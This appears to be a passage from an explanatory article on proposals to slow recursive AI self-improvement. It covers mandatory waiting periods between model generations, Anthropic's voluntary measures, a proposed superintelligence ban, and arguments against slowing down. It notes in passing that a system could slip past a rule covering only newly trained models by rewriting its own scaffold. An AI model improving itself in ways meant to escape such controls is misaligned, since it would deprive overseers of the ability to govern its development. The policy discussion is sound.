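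Under the speed limit, a new frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build more advanced models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version that exempts safety work. If every model had to wait before helping with the next, there could be at most 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait and four with a 90-day wait. Training time would reduce both figures.

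The longer wait could make a difference. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so under a 90-day rule, the first would probably still have been waiting when the second was ready. But older models could continue to help with research. A rule that covered only newly trained models would also miss a system that improved by rewriting its scaffold.

Anthropic has taken other steps voluntarily. Since mid-October, six METR researchers have had access to its new models similar to what its employees have, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. The company also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment.

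Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A ban would aim to prevent the self-improvement loop from starting, whereas a waiting period lets it continue at a limited speed. But to enforce a ban, governments would need a workable test for when a system had become too capable and a way to detect secret projects.

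### The case against slowing down

Slower AI development could delay medical treatments and other benefits, and let less careful developers catch up. Amodei rejects a full pause partly for these reasons, and argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He estimates that the top American laboratories are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese developers is rarely more than six to 12 months. If each 90-day wait delayed American laboratories by the full 90 days and Chinese developers did not wait, two to four waits would use up that lead.

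This argument is strongest if the leading developer can control what it builds. If nobody can yet control a self-improving system, building one first does not remove the danger. A lead could still help if the developer used it to pause and make the system safer, but the developer would have to know when to pause.

Another objection is that regulation could concentrate power. Brivael Le Pogam, a technology entrepreneur, argues that Amodei's plan does not explain who would control the officials with authority to stop AI development. He also expects that if only rich companies can afford to follow the rules, the rules will protect those companies from competition, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a strongly partisan account. These are reasons to limit an agency's powers and let courts review its decisions, but they have no bearing on whether an unregulated loop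 would be safe.

Delay could make a later takeoff faster. Barrett and Baum discuss the possibility that a seed AI built earlier would improve more slowly because its hardware and programming tools would be less advanced. If a pause stopped AI research while factories kept producing better chips, the first self-improving system after the pause could have far more computing power. Developers would have had more time to make it safe, but a faster takeoff would give them less time to react to a mistake.
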